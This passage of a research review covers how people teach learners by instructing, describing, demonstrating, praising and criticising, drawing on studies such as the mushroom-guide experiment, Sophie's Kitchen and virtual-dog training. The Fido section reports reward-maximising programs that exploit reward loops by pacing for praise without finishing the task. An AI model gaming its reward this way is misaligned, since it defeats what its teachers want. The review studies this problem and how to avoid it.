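Word counts also leave out pointing and demonstration. Nine of the ten teachers used the mouse to point at or circle objects, mostly when introducing something new, and WubbleWorld teachers sometimes wrote "watch me" and moved the block themselves. In *How Players Speak to an Intelligent Game Character Using Natural Language Messages*, Allison, Luger and Hofmann had 18 high-school students play Minecraft with a companion that appeared to learn from their actions as well as their messages, though a person controlled it. The students sent 186 messages, or about ten each. When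 a learner can watch, teachers may give few instructions simply because they are showing it what to do.

### Comparing the tasks

| Source and unit | Telling the learner what to do | Describing | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues: 1,040 episodes of the shape game | 6%, after the event | 34%, what is valuable | 63% |
| Gella and colleagues: about 25,700 labels on Commanders' speech | 43%, almost all before or during the work | 27%, mostly where things are | 10% praise, 0.2% criticism |
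| Morrison and colleagues: 44 messages from one wall-building lesson | 48%, during the work | 30% the scene, 9% rules | 11% |

The last row covers one person's lesson and shouldn't carry much weight. The first two rows use far more data, but they differ in unit, timing and what counts as "describing", so comparing the figures in a column gives only a rough idea of the contrast.

Some of that contrast comes from what the learner lacked. In the shape game, the learner already knew how to collect objects and only needed to know which ones the teacher preferred. In TEACh, the Follower needed to know what the chore was and where the mug was. The WubbleWorld student needed to learn a procedure and several new terms. In each case, much of the teacher's language supplied the information the learner lacked.

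Some tasks elicit almost nothing but instructions. In *At Your Command!*, Weigelt, Steurer and Tichy (2020) asked 870 people without special training to teach a robot new functions in their own words, and collected 3,168 texts. They looked for a declaration that names the new function and for the steps that make it up. In 36.93% of cases, people never expressed the intention to teach. A robot that received only the steps might carry them out immediately without learning the new function, so the purpose of an instruction may be unclear even when its form is clear.

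People's phrasing also depends on who they think they are teaching. *Let's do that first!* (Marge, Gervits and colleagues, 2020) compared instructions given to humans and to robots. People were significantly more direct with robots about what they wanted done, and spent more of the dialogue with humans on updating each other's beliefs. The learners in both the shape game and TEACh were human, so people might give a robot doing the same work fewer explanations and more commands.

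Across these tasks, teachers who could type freely and watch the learner act used several forms of feedback, often within a few messages of each other. A learner that accepted only one form would have missed much of that feedback. The proportions don't generalize in the same way, and 63% in particular is not a general rate of praise and criticism. The household robot that charges in the wrong room is closest to the shape game, since it acts alone, its owner comments afterwards, and it lacks information about her preference. She would probably evaluate and describe a good deal. If she came in while it was still rolling towards the kitchen, she would more likely tell it where to go.

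## When do people tell a learner what to do, and when do they explain what is valuable?

An owner who sees her robot heading to the kitchen to charge can correct that one decision by saying "Go to the living room." If she is about to leave for a month, the same instruction may not help for long, because someone could move the furniture or plug a lamp into the outlet. An explanation such as "I don't like you charging where people cook" covers more of the situations she won't be there to see. *How to talk so AI will learn*, by Sumers and colleagues, turns this intuition into a model and tests it on people giving advice. In the model, what a teacher should say depends on the horizon, which is the number of decisions she expects the learner to base on one utterance.

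### A guide, a tourist and nine kinds of mushroom

The teacher in the model is a guide to a forest where nine kinds of mushroom grow. Each kind has one of three colours and one of three textures, and its value is the sum of its colour's value and its texture's value. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots are worth +1, a solid surface 0 and stripes −1. Mushrooms therefore range in value from −3 for striped blue to +3 for spotted green.

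The learner is a tourist who knows none of these values. Each patch contains three different kinds of mushroom, which makes 84 possible patches. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch on the route. The guide sees only the first patch and can say only one thing.

She can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom", or describe the value of one feature, such as "Green is +2". A literal-minded tourist follows an instruction if the named mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, he adds the stated value to every mushroom with that feature, treats the features he hasn't heard about as worth zero on average, and usually picks the mushroom with the highest estimated value.

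The model scores each possible utterance like this:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the average number of points the tourist can expect from the visible patch after hearing the utterance, given that he sometimes picks at random or makes a poor choice. U_future is the same average across all the patches he might visit next, weighted by their probability. H, the horizon, is the number of patches he will visit. The visible patch is one of them, so U_present has a weight of 1/H and U_future has the remaining weight. If he visits only one patch, U_future has no weight, and if he visits four, U_present has a weight of 1/4.

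Every instruction loses three quarters of its value once the tourist moves on to other patches. "Take the spotted red mushroom" earns 1 point wherever there is one, but only a third of patches contain one. In the others, the tourist picks at random from kinds that average slightly less than zero, so the instruction is worth 0.25 points per patch over all 84 patches. By the same calculation, even "Take the spotted green mushroom" is worth only 0.75.

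"Green is +2" does much better. It earned an average of 1.28 points per choice in simulations from *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), which used the same scoring but replaced the mushrooms with coloured shapes. The statement doesn't help in a patch without a green mushroom, though. If the guide is in such a patch and the best mushroom there is a spotted red one, the model predicts that her advice will depend on her horizon. With a short horizon, she steers the tourist towards the red mushroom. With a longer one, she warns him about blue. With an even longer one, she tells him about green, although the patch has no green mushrooms.

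### Where the two forms tie

In an invented example of the trade-off, an instruction is worth 2.0 points now and 0.2 at each later patch, while a description is worth 1.4 now and 1.0 at each later patch.

| Horizon | Value of the instruction | Value of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | ½ × 2.0 + ½ × 0.2 = 1.1 | ½ × 1.4 + ½ × 1.0 = 1.2 |
| 4 | ¼ × 2.0 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.65 | ¼ × 1.4 + ¾ × 1.0 = 1.1 |

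The instruction earns 0.6 points more than the description in the visible patch but 0.8 points less in each later one, so the two would tie after 0.75 later patches, or H = 1.75 patches in total. Tourists visit a whole number of patches, so a guide who always picks the better option gives the instruction when H = 1 and the description when H is 2 or more.

In the model, the number β sets how reliably teachers pick the better option, as it does in Jeon and colleagues' model of feedback as a choice. Sumers and colleagues used β = 3 when they compared the model with people. A guide with that β and only these two utterances to choose from would instruct 86% of the time at H = 1, but describe 57% of the time at H = 2 and 79% at H = 4. The model therefore predicts that people will mix the two forms, most of all when the values are close.

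The crossing point also depends on how many options the learner faces. With three mushrooms in a patch, one feature is often enough to single out the best, so the guide loses little by describing it, even when the tourist is going nowhere else. With all nine on show, an instruction can pick out the spotted green one, which no single feature does. In the researchers' simulations, instructions became more attractive as patches grew. Before anyone tried the task on people, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reported that with three mushrooms per patch, simulated teachers with a β of 10, who rarely choose a worse option, stopped instructing altogether once the horizon passed 2.

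### What 99 guides chose

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 paid participants through the website Prolific and kept the 99 who passed checks on comprehension and attention. Each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. Each tourist's itinerary had one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones, giving a horizon of 1, 2 or 4. Participants could open a panel listing the value of every feature, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

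For each tourist, participants clicked "Instruct Them" or "Teach Them" and completed the message from drop-down menus. The menus allowed nine instructions, one for each mushroom, and 16 descriptions, each pairing one of four features (green, blue, spotted or striped) with one of four values (−2, −1, +1 or +2). The researchers left out red, solid and the value 0 so that describing wouldn't take much more effort than instructing.

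Participants favoured instructions at a horizon of H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. Overall, they chose 1,203 instructions (43%) and 1,569 descriptions (57%). According to the main text, 96 of the 99 participants used both forms. According to the appendix, 93 used both, three only instructed and three only described. Participants differed considerably in how readily they gave instructions, but nearly all described more as the horizon grew.

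The researchers used chi-square tests to check whether choices differed between horizons. The shift was very large between H = 1 and H = 2, χ²(26, 1856) = 336.1, p < .001, and small between H = 2 and H = 4, χ²(26, 1833) = 40.3, p = .04. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom and the number of utterances, and the statistic would average 26 if the horizon made no difference. The formula also predicts a smaller second shift, since the weight on the future rises from 0 to ½ and then to ¾.

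The second result is weak evidence on its own. The test has 26 degrees of freedom, so it must be comparing individual utterances and not just the two forms. Part of the difference could therefore come from people describing different features at H = 4, even if they didn't use descriptions more often. The test also treats all utterances as independent, although each participant supplied 28 of them.

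The instructions suggest that people had the later patches in mind. Spotted green mushrooms, the most valuable kind, grew in a third of the patches, but 43% of instructions named them. People may have been more willing to give an instruction when it named a mushroom the tourist should keep looking for. The other 57% named something less valuable, such as a solid green mushroom, which might well have been the best choice in that patch. A learner who treats such an instruction as permanent will keep picking solid green mushrooms even when spotted green ones grow beside them.

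### How far the result carries

The experiment shows that people can take the horizon into account when someone has explained it to them. The researchers told participants to consider each itinerary and explained that a tourist who couldn't find the named mushroom would pick at random. They also presented descriptions as "teaching", which may have made the description button seem like the right choice for a long trip. The owner of a household robot gets no such explanation and may not think about next week's decisions.

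The menus ruled out much of what people do in free chat. Participants couldn't praise the tourist, give a reason, or combine the two forms, as in "Take the spotted red one, because spots are good." They also never saw what the tourists picked. Their choices therefore stayed close to their own idea of what would help, but they couldn't learn which advice worked badly and change it.

Each tourist heard only one utterance. This limit matters most because it forces the guide to choose between instructing and describing. A guide who could speak twice would tell the tourist what to do at the visible patch, then describe what is valuable to help with the other patches. The WubbleWorld teachers did something similar when they mixed orders with rules.

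The horizon may still explain part of the contrast between household chores and the shape game. An instruction from a TEACh Commander only had to be useful until the next message, while advice in the shape game had to work for a new set of objects. But the two tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the model. The model also leaves out evaluative feedback.

If teachers choose their words according to the horizon, a learner can infer the horizon from what they say. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that does this.

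### True descriptions and useful exaggerations

The model predicted that a guide who cares only about the tourist's score would often exaggerate, but the participants almost never did.

In the model, exaggeration can earn more points because tourists don't always pick the best mushroom. Suppose a patch has one spotted mushroom, which is also the best of the three. With the researchers' settings, a tourist who hears the true statement "Spots are +1" picks it about 91% of the time, while one who hears the false statement "Spots are +2" picks it more than 99% of the time. Participants regularly chose the true value even though it earned fewer points.

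In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, only 36% of statements were true when a teacher who cared only about points considered just the three options in front of the learner. The figure rose to 53% when the teacher had to consider all nine options at once. For a version that always chose the highest-scoring statement and broke ties in favor of the truth, it rose from 49% to 100%. An exaggeration that helps with one choice tends to mislead the learner on another, so telling the truth becomes a better way to earn points as the learner faces more choices. But the mushroom model already includes the tourist's later choices, and it still predicts more exaggeration than people produced.

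People may also be truthful because they expect to say more later. If a tourist hears "Spots are +2" and then learns the true values of the colours, he will think that a spotted blue mushroom is as good as a solid red one, when it is really a point worse. The experiment's guides spoke only once, so they would never have had to deal with that confusion, but teachers in ordinary life often do.

The attention checks may also have encouraged truthfulness by giving participants the impression that the task was about reporting values correctly. In eight extra trials, participants had to describe spots or stripes as either +1 or −1, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose the true value fewer than seven times. A participant who liked to exaggerate could still pass, because +2 was not an option.

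People are more willing to say false things when the alternative is silence. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments, which found that people care about both truth and usefulness and make a graded trade-off when the two conflict. In the second experiment, described in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a patch and a ready-made statement, and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. For example, "Red is +1" would be false, because red is worth 0, but helpful in a patch where it steers the tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. The more a false statement helped, the more willing people were to make it. Asking them to concentrate on honesty or on helpfulness also shifted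 their choices in that direction.

These results are compatible with the finding that the 99 guides were almost perfectly truthful. A guide with a full menu can usually find something both true and useful to say, so she gains little by saying something false. With the slider, a guide who refused to say something false could give no help at all. A robot's owner can phrase her remarks however she likes, so her position is usually closer to that of a guide with a full menu. In the mushroom experiment, guides with a full menu gave values that a learner could take nearly at face value.

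### Showing and telling

A teacher can also show the learner what to do instead of telling them. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared language with demonstration in a game much like the earlier one with coloured shapes. The researchers assigned each pair of players to one method, so the results show which method taught better, not which one people would have chosen.

The first experiment had 416 participants, in 208 pairs. There were eight kinds of objects, which were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Each kind was worth either +1 or −1. After each round, the teacher typed messages in one condition and replayed the round while the learner watched in the other. At the end, learners had to give the value of all eight kinds.

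The rule that determined the objects' values had three levels of difficulty. The simplest depended on one feature, so pink objects might be good and blue ones bad. The middle level combined two features, so a teacher might have to explain that the good objects were "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest used all three features.

Learners taught with language knew more at the end than those taught by demonstration, and their advantage grew as the rule got harder. The reported coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rule, 2.3 times for the middle one and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = .045). For example, if the teacher collected mostly triangles, the learner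 might decide that all triangles were good and miss the exceptions.

Language could have worked better than demonstration because it lets people say anything they like, or because it lets them name features. The second experiment, with 568 people in 284 pairs, separated these explanations. Some teachers saw only where the good and bad objects were, not their colours, shapes or fills, so they had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". One teacher spelled out the value of every object in every round. These teachers typed more than those who could see the features, but their learners knew less about the rule. Even with the simplest rule, these pairs scored lower overall than pairs who used demonstration.

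Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations. About 75% of them (1,078 of 1,430) took a route with the highest possible score, which a teacher can find without knowing what colour anything is.

Language was better when teachers could use it to describe features. A message about the top left corner or an instruction to take one particular mushroom is little help later. Even a description of features has limits. An owner can explain to a robot that she doesn't want it near the good chairs, but the explanation is useful only if the robot can identify those chairs. If it can't, she may do better to show it where to go.

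With the middle rule, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. A teacher who gives a perfect demonstration may therefore have little idea that the learner is struggling. When people taught with language instead, teachers and learners both found the game easy if the teacher could see the features and hard if she couldn't.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Show or Tell?* (2020), also found language more precise and demonstration more robust. It adds that precision has a drawback, because many teachers named the most valuable objects ("pink circles") immediately but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. A demonstration includes some evidence about everything the teacher passes by.

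Task difficulty had a similar effect in simulations. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), neural networks that had to develop their own way of teaching did better with demonstrations on easy tasks and with language on harder ones. Among people, demonstrations did not outperform language on the simplest rule, perhaps because people already shared a language, while the networks had to invent one.

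All the rules in *Show or tell?* were combinations of named features, which are easy to put into words. Sumers and colleagues point out that demonstration is widespread in music, dance, cooking, sport and medical procedures, even though these fields have large specialized vocabularies. Someone who wants a robot to fold towels in a particular way might find it easier to fold one than to describe the folds. If she talks while she folds, she could also teach the robot the words she will need for later corrections.

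## Do people use praise and criticism only to judge what the learner has just done?

The guides in the mushroom experiment could instruct or describe, but they could not give praise. Most reward learners treat praise as a judgment of the action they have just finished. People do use praise and criticism this way, but they also praise actions that a robot is about to take, use approval to point out what it should pick up next, and encourage learners that are still getting the task wrong.

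### Speaking before the robot has finished

Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, studied what people said when they taught a robotic dinosaur, one-on-one and without a script, which toy buildings to knock down. Teachers didn't wait for the robot to finish an action before they spoke, so the researchers divided teaching speech into three phases. Direction comes before an action, guidance while the robot is showing what it intends to do, and feedback after the action.

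For example, a teacher might give the instruction "Get the red one" before the dinosaur moves, then say "No, no, no" as it turns towards a blue building and "Good boy" once the red building has fallen. "No, no, no" is harder to classify than the instruction because it sounds like a judgment, but the dinosaur hasn't done anything wrong yet.

A learner that attaches praise to the last completed action can learn the opposite of what the teacher meant when she praises what it is about to do. Suppose the dinosaur has just knocked down a blue building that the teacher wanted to keep. It turns towards a red one and she says "Yes, good!" The learner will learn that she wants blue buildings knocked down. Knox and Stone's TAMER spreads feedback over a window of recent behaviour. This helps when people react late, but the window doesn't include actions that haven't started yet.

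*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER with four buttons instead of two. One pair is for feedback on what the learner does, and the other is for behaviour that shows what it intends to do. The two kinds of behaviour can overlap. For example, a stalking cat that freezes low to the ground stays hidden but also shows that it is about to pounce. Spoken feedback doesn't come with separate buttons, so the learner would have to work out from the timing and the words which kind of behaviour the person means.

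How early people respond depends partly on how the robot behaves. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020), a robot pointed at objects and participants gave feedback on its choices. In some sessions it moved mechanically, and participants began their feedback, on average, about halfway through the pointing. In others it looked at its target first, and participants began during the look and were already giving relevant feedback when the pointing started. The study was small, with 23 participants judging from the reported tests. Participants also rated the robot's likeability and capacity for joy differently in the two kinds of session, so the look may have done more than reveal the target.

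The same robot sometimes made an uncertain movement that didn't point at anything. Participants tended to respond with negative feedback, slight when the action was right and stronger when it was wrong. The researchers suspect people noticed that the robot needed help and were trying to tell it something.

Kim and colleagues also found that teachers varied their vocal input according to how well the dinosaur had done so far. This conflicts with a common assumption in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The assumption, also used in TAMER, is that the reward for an act doesn't depend on the learner's past performance.

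Teachers also used intensely emotional voices without being asked to. Typed collections such as TEACh and the shape game lose this information, because a muttered "no" and a shrieked "no" look identical in a transcript. But even a learner that could hear the teacher couldn't treat volume as the size of the reward, since a teacher might shriek because the wrong building is about to fall or because she is enjoying herself.

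### Sophie's Kitchen

Much of the evidence about what people try to do with a reward comes from a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Players sent rewards with a mouse-controlled slider and couldn't talk or type to the learner, so this is not evidence about speech.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action will lead to. At any moment, the teacher could drag the mouse up to give a positive reward or down to give a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. All but one of the teachers taught Sophie the task successfully.

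Players could also click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. Sophie's algorithm ignored this information. The researchers had included the option only to see how people would use it.

The instructions said that players could send only feedback and couldn't tell Sophie what to do, but many tried anyway. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards were about the last object Sophie had used. The clearest sign was that 15 players rewarded the bowl or the tray at least once while it sat empty on the shelf. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, so the researchers took these rewards to mean "use this next".

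Interviews partly supported this reading. Many players said they had used object rewards to show Sophie what to use or avoid. Others said they never understood how Sophie interpreted these rewards, so some of the strange ones may have come from confusion.

Q-learning treats an early reward as a reward for whatever came before it. If Sophie has just picked up the eggs and the player sends +1 to the bowl, the algorithm credits picking up the eggs. This is harmless if the eggs were the right choice but strengthens a mistake if they weren't.

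The study suggests that designers who let people give only approval and disapproval can't assume people will use them only to judge what the learner has done. It doesn't show that people like to give instructions through praise, because the slider was their only channel, and someone who can talk will probably just say "Get the bowl."

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) then gave players a second channel. They could still send feedback with the left mouse button, but they could also right-click an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, and she would try to choose an action that involved it. Sophie learned better with this channel, both from ordinary players and from an expert who trained 20 agents by a strict protocol. In another version, Sophie looked back and forth between the objects she was considering before she acted. Players who saw this gave her less guidance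 when she had few options, and more when she had many, than players who didn't. In all, 200 people took part in the follow-up studies, which also used a physical robot called Leonardo.

Players in the original game also changed their approach as they came to understand the learner. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to tire of giving feedback. By the third quarter, many players were sending about one reward for every action, and the average over whole sessions was 0.77. Several players said they kept going once they realised their feedback was working, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many described her as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, which accurately describes Q-learning. Many also stopped using the object-specific rewards, having correctly concluded that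 they made no difference.

This is sensible teaching, but it doesn't suit Q-learning, which benefits most from early rewards. Players gave more rewards later, after they had seen that rewards helped.

### A dog that never reaches the house

A reward can be an incentive, something the learner wants more of, or a message that the learner has done the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated which of these people have in mind when they teach. The two can be distinguished only when a task has several steps. If a dog gets a biscuit for a single action, such as pressing a lever, the biscuit both encourages the dog to repeat the action and signals that the action was right.

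Suppose Fido's owner wants him to walk along a path to the house. He needs three steps to reach the doorstep and a fourth to go in. She gives him a treat worth 1 point for each step towards the house, including the last, and a mild scolding worth −½ point for each step back. Training stops when he goes in.

| What Fido does | Steps | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight into the house | 4 | 4 |
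| Walks to the doorstep, steps back and forward three times, then goes in | 10 | 5.5 |
| Walks to the doorstep and steps back and forward 100 times | 203 | 53 |

Each trip back and forth earns ½ point. A dog that only wants points will pace in front of the house for as long as training lasts. If it knows it has ten steps, it will pace first and go in at the end. Ho and colleagues call this pattern a positive reward cycle.

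The owner could end the loop by giving a treat only when he goes in, or by making the penalty for each step back larger than the reward for the next step forward. If a step back scored −1½, he would lose ½ point each time he stepped back and then forward again.

A dog that treats the treats as messages doesn't have this problem. In the researchers' model, such a learner applies Bayes' rule to every policy that the teacher might want:

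P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here π* is the policy the teacher wants, h is everything that has happened so far, and each f is the feedback she gave when the learner took action a in situation s. Suppose Fido thinks a step forward is equally likely to be right or wrong, and expects a treat for 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. After one treat, he is 90% sure the step was right, and after a second treat for the same step, he is about 99% sure. He learns almost nothing from a third, so he has no reason to go back for it.

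This gives a way to test what teachers intend. Teachers who think of treats as incentives should avoid creating loops, or remove any that a learner starts to exploit, whereas teachers who think of treats as messages have no reason to worry about loops.

### What people did with virtual dogs and a virtual child

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs each take one step on a grid of nine tiles. The aim was to teach the dogs to follow the path to a house and keep out of a garden. Participants responded to each step with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

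Thirty-six of the 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one loop. The researchers counted a loop that passed through the garden only if the participant had said that a dog would prefer its combination of punishments and rewards to getting nothing. Most of these people therefore created a loop even though they accepted that a dog would find it worthwhile.

Their feedback mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded steps in the right direction and punished steps in the wrong one. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted the second pattern. The 16 may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or they may have assumed that it could tell path from garden. Either way, their praise was as much about the path as about the dog's action.

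The slider mixed shocks and biscuits, which look like incentives, with scolding and praise, which look like messages, and this might have affected the result. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half used a scale of physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and half used a scale of words only. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale contained loops, as did feedback from 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale.

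The next experiments used a single dog that improved from day to day, whatever the participant did. After two days of perfect performance, the dog walked a six-step loop along the path, through the garden and back to the start. The 37 participants' feedback for this loop still added up to +0.67 on average, on a scale where the largest single reward was 1. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop. The total was +0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. By then, participants had reduced their rewards for correct steps along the path but had not stopped giving them. This is the weakest result for the communication account, although other loops may still have earned more reward than punishment.

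Teachers had the best chance to notice the problem in the third set of experiments, because the learner responded to their feedback. Three groups of 180 people each trained one of six programs over ten game days. Four of the programs maximised reward and two treated it as a message. Simulated teachers who gave rewards as incentives could teach all six, so the task was possible.

Human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the programs that interpreted feedback as a message. The reward-maximising programs often walked up and down the path, collecting praise without ever entering the house. Teachers who watched this happen didn't cut their rewards any faster than teachers of the other programs. In the first group, they gave slightly more reward to the reward-maximising programs that could plan ahead, which are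 the best at exploiting a loop.

In the third group, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom on the wooden floor and keep his muddy feet off the white carpet. Teachers could only scold him harshly or mildly, praise him strongly or mildly, or give no feedback. The pattern was the same. This version is the closest to spoken teaching, but participants still pressed a button instead of choosing their own words. A parent whose real child was pacing up and down the hall would tell him to stop and go to the bathroom.

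People may still mean their rewards as incentives but be bad at designing them. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning create such loops by mistake. That could explain the first experiment, in which nobody saw the consequences. It is a less convincing explanation for the last set, where the dog paced up and down in front of people who had been promised a bonus that depended on its performance. Still, it is easier to notice that a dog is pacing than to work out that one's own praise is the cause.

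Research on punishment between people fits the communication account. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval at no cost to the offender to work as well as one that imposes a cost. Ho and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed they had understood the message.

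Not every reward learner will end up pacing outside the house. This can happen when a program treats praise as points to collect over many steps. In the shape game, teachers commented only after the episode was over, so the learner couldn't repeat a step for more praise. Programs that maximize only the next reward can also avoid these loops, but Ho and colleagues point out that they then can't use what they have learned to plan ahead. The two uses of reward can also mix. A biscuit is a natural sign of approval because dogs like biscuits, and few people would use one to mean "wrong".

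### Why is there more praise than criticism?

On average, 69.8% of the rewards that players sent in Sophie's Kitchen were positive. The imbalance was far greater in TEACh, where annotators found hardly any criticism.

The simplest explanation for the bias toward praise is that learners improve and so deserve more of it. Thomaz and colleagues checked this by looking at the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Most players were already sending more positive rewards than negative ones, so improvement can't explain the whole bias in that game. It probably explains more of the imbalance in TEACh, which includes only successful sessions.

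Some of the praise was probably encouragement. Several players said in interviews that they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues planned a version of the game in which players could encourage Sophie in general ("Doing good Sophie!") as well as comment on a particular action ("That was good!"). According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012) of Thomaz and Breazeal's paper *Teachable robots* (2008), positive and negative rewards evened out once people could aim rewards at the robot itself. This result is the most direct evidence for any of these explanations. We would expect it if people had been using rewards meant for actions to encourage the robot because they had no other way to do so.

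Politeness would produce a similar pattern, and Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have felt bad about sending negative rewards. Ho and colleagues' first experiment with virtual dogs partly tests this explanation. Half of the 24 steps ended in the garden, so a teacher who punished those steps and rewarded the rest with equal strength would average zero. The actual average was −0.03, so people showed no reluctance to scold or shock a dog they would never see again. However, they had to respond to every step, whereas Sophie's players could keep quiet when they disapproved, and a polite teacher is perhaps more likely to say nothing than to praise a mistake. Politeness probably also matters more between two people, as in TEACh, than towards a cartoon dog.

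Players may also have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't react visibly to a negative reward, so she could seem to be ignoring it. Thomaz and her colleagues therefore built a version in which Sophie responded to negative feedback by reversing her last action if she could, for example by putting down something she had just picked up. Thomaz reports that treating positive and negative feedback differently in this way made learning more efficient and robust, and MacQuarrie likewise says in a summary that Sophie learned faster. This shows that it is useful to treat criticism as "undo that", but not that people criticise more when the learner responds, as this explanation of the bias requires.

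The guidance that players sent may account for another part. A positive reward for an empty bowl counts towards the 69.8%, although the player wasn't praising anything. The overall percentage doesn't show how large this part is, but such rewards make the figure overstate how often players approved of what Sophie had done.

The bias matters for a reward learner because it makes praise less informative than criticism. Suppose that half of a learner's actions are right, and that a teacher responds positively to 90% of the right actions and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 70% of her responses will be positive, about the same share as in Sophie's Kitchen. Praise will raise the probability that an action was right from 50% to only 64%, while criticism will lower it to 17%. A learner that gives both the same weight will be too confident that the actions the teacher praised were right.

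How much a learner can infer from praise also depends on why the teacher is being kind. If she is encouraging a struggling beginner, her praise is uninformative in the first lesson but becomes more informative once she stops worrying about the learner's confidence. If she is being polite, her praise may stay uninformative throughout, and the learner would do better to pay attention to her silences. Praise can even suggest that the teacher has a low opinion of the learner. A robot told "Great job" for plugging itself into an outlet may learn mainly that its owner hadn't expected it to succeed. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who believed that a teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one.

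## How does feedback change as the learner succeeds or fails?

Teachers adapt their encouragement and other parts of their teaching to how well the learner is doing. As learners improve, teachers explain less and judge more, and they may criticise an action they praised earlier. When a learner fails, teachers may explain again, break the task into smaller steps or just speak louder.

Learners usually improve over time, which makes changes in feedback hard to interpret. Near the end of a lesson, the learner may be more capable, but the teacher may also be tired or have nothing left to explain. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the learner's performance gets worse over time.

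### A bad round in the shape game

In the game with coloured shapes, teachers relied on descriptions in the early episodes and moved towards evaluations as scores rose. Sumers and colleagues call this scaffolding, a term from educational research for help that a teacher withdraws as the pupil learns to manage alone.

It makes sense for descriptions to come before praise, because they tell a beginner about objects they may never have touched. Once the learner collects the right objects every time, the teacher has little left to describe, and "Great job" is enough to keep the learner going.

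At level 6, learners scored poorly and the trend reversed, with teachers describing more and evaluating less. The level's layout probably caused the low scores, since the objects had the same positions and values for every pair and differed only in colour and shape. If teachers had been moving towards short evaluations only because they were tired or had already explained everything, they should not have gone back to explaining at a hard level. The reversal therefore suggests that they were responding to the learner's performance.

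As a group, teachers explained more after a bad round. They could have kept the same proportion of evaluation by criticizing the learner, since comments like "Not a good move" also count as evaluation. Some teachers became frustrated with learners who ignored their advice.

Still, this is one level in one game, and Sumers and colleagues show the reversal in a graph without testing it. Level 6 may have placed objects together in a way that called for advice teachers hadn't yet given, which would explain both the extra description and the low score. An experimenter could test whether failure itself changes the feedback by playing the learner and failing in episodes chosen at random.

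In a second experiment, learners scored higher on average when the teacher could respond to what they did. Sumers and colleagues had 148 new participants each teach one of three programs live. They also trained the same programs on messages saved from the human pairs, which responded to someone else's successes and mistakes. The programs averaged 35%, 43% and 35% of the highest possible score with live teachers, compared with 31%, 38% and 25% with saved messages. In a regression, live teaching had no significant effect overall, but its advantage grew significantly over the episodes (p = .02), as we would expect if teachers adapt to a learner while watching it. However, the live teachers were recruited through a different website than the human pairs, so they may have differed in other ways too.

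### More feedback late in the lesson

The 12 people who taught a simulated aircraft to find cargo boats also did most of their evaluation late in the sessions. Kaochar and colleagues divided the sessions into three periods and counted how much of each kind of teaching occurred in each period.

| Kind of teaching | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and frowning faces | 7.5% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
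| Demonstrations | 32.3% | 34.7% | 32.9% |
| Labelled examples | 33.9% | 38.8% | 37.3% |

The use of demonstrations stayed level. Kaochar and colleagues report that the use of examples did too, but the percentages in the row for examples add up to 110, so at least one of them is wrong. If the first is a misprint for 23.9%, the row adds up to 100 and the use of examples rose after the first period.

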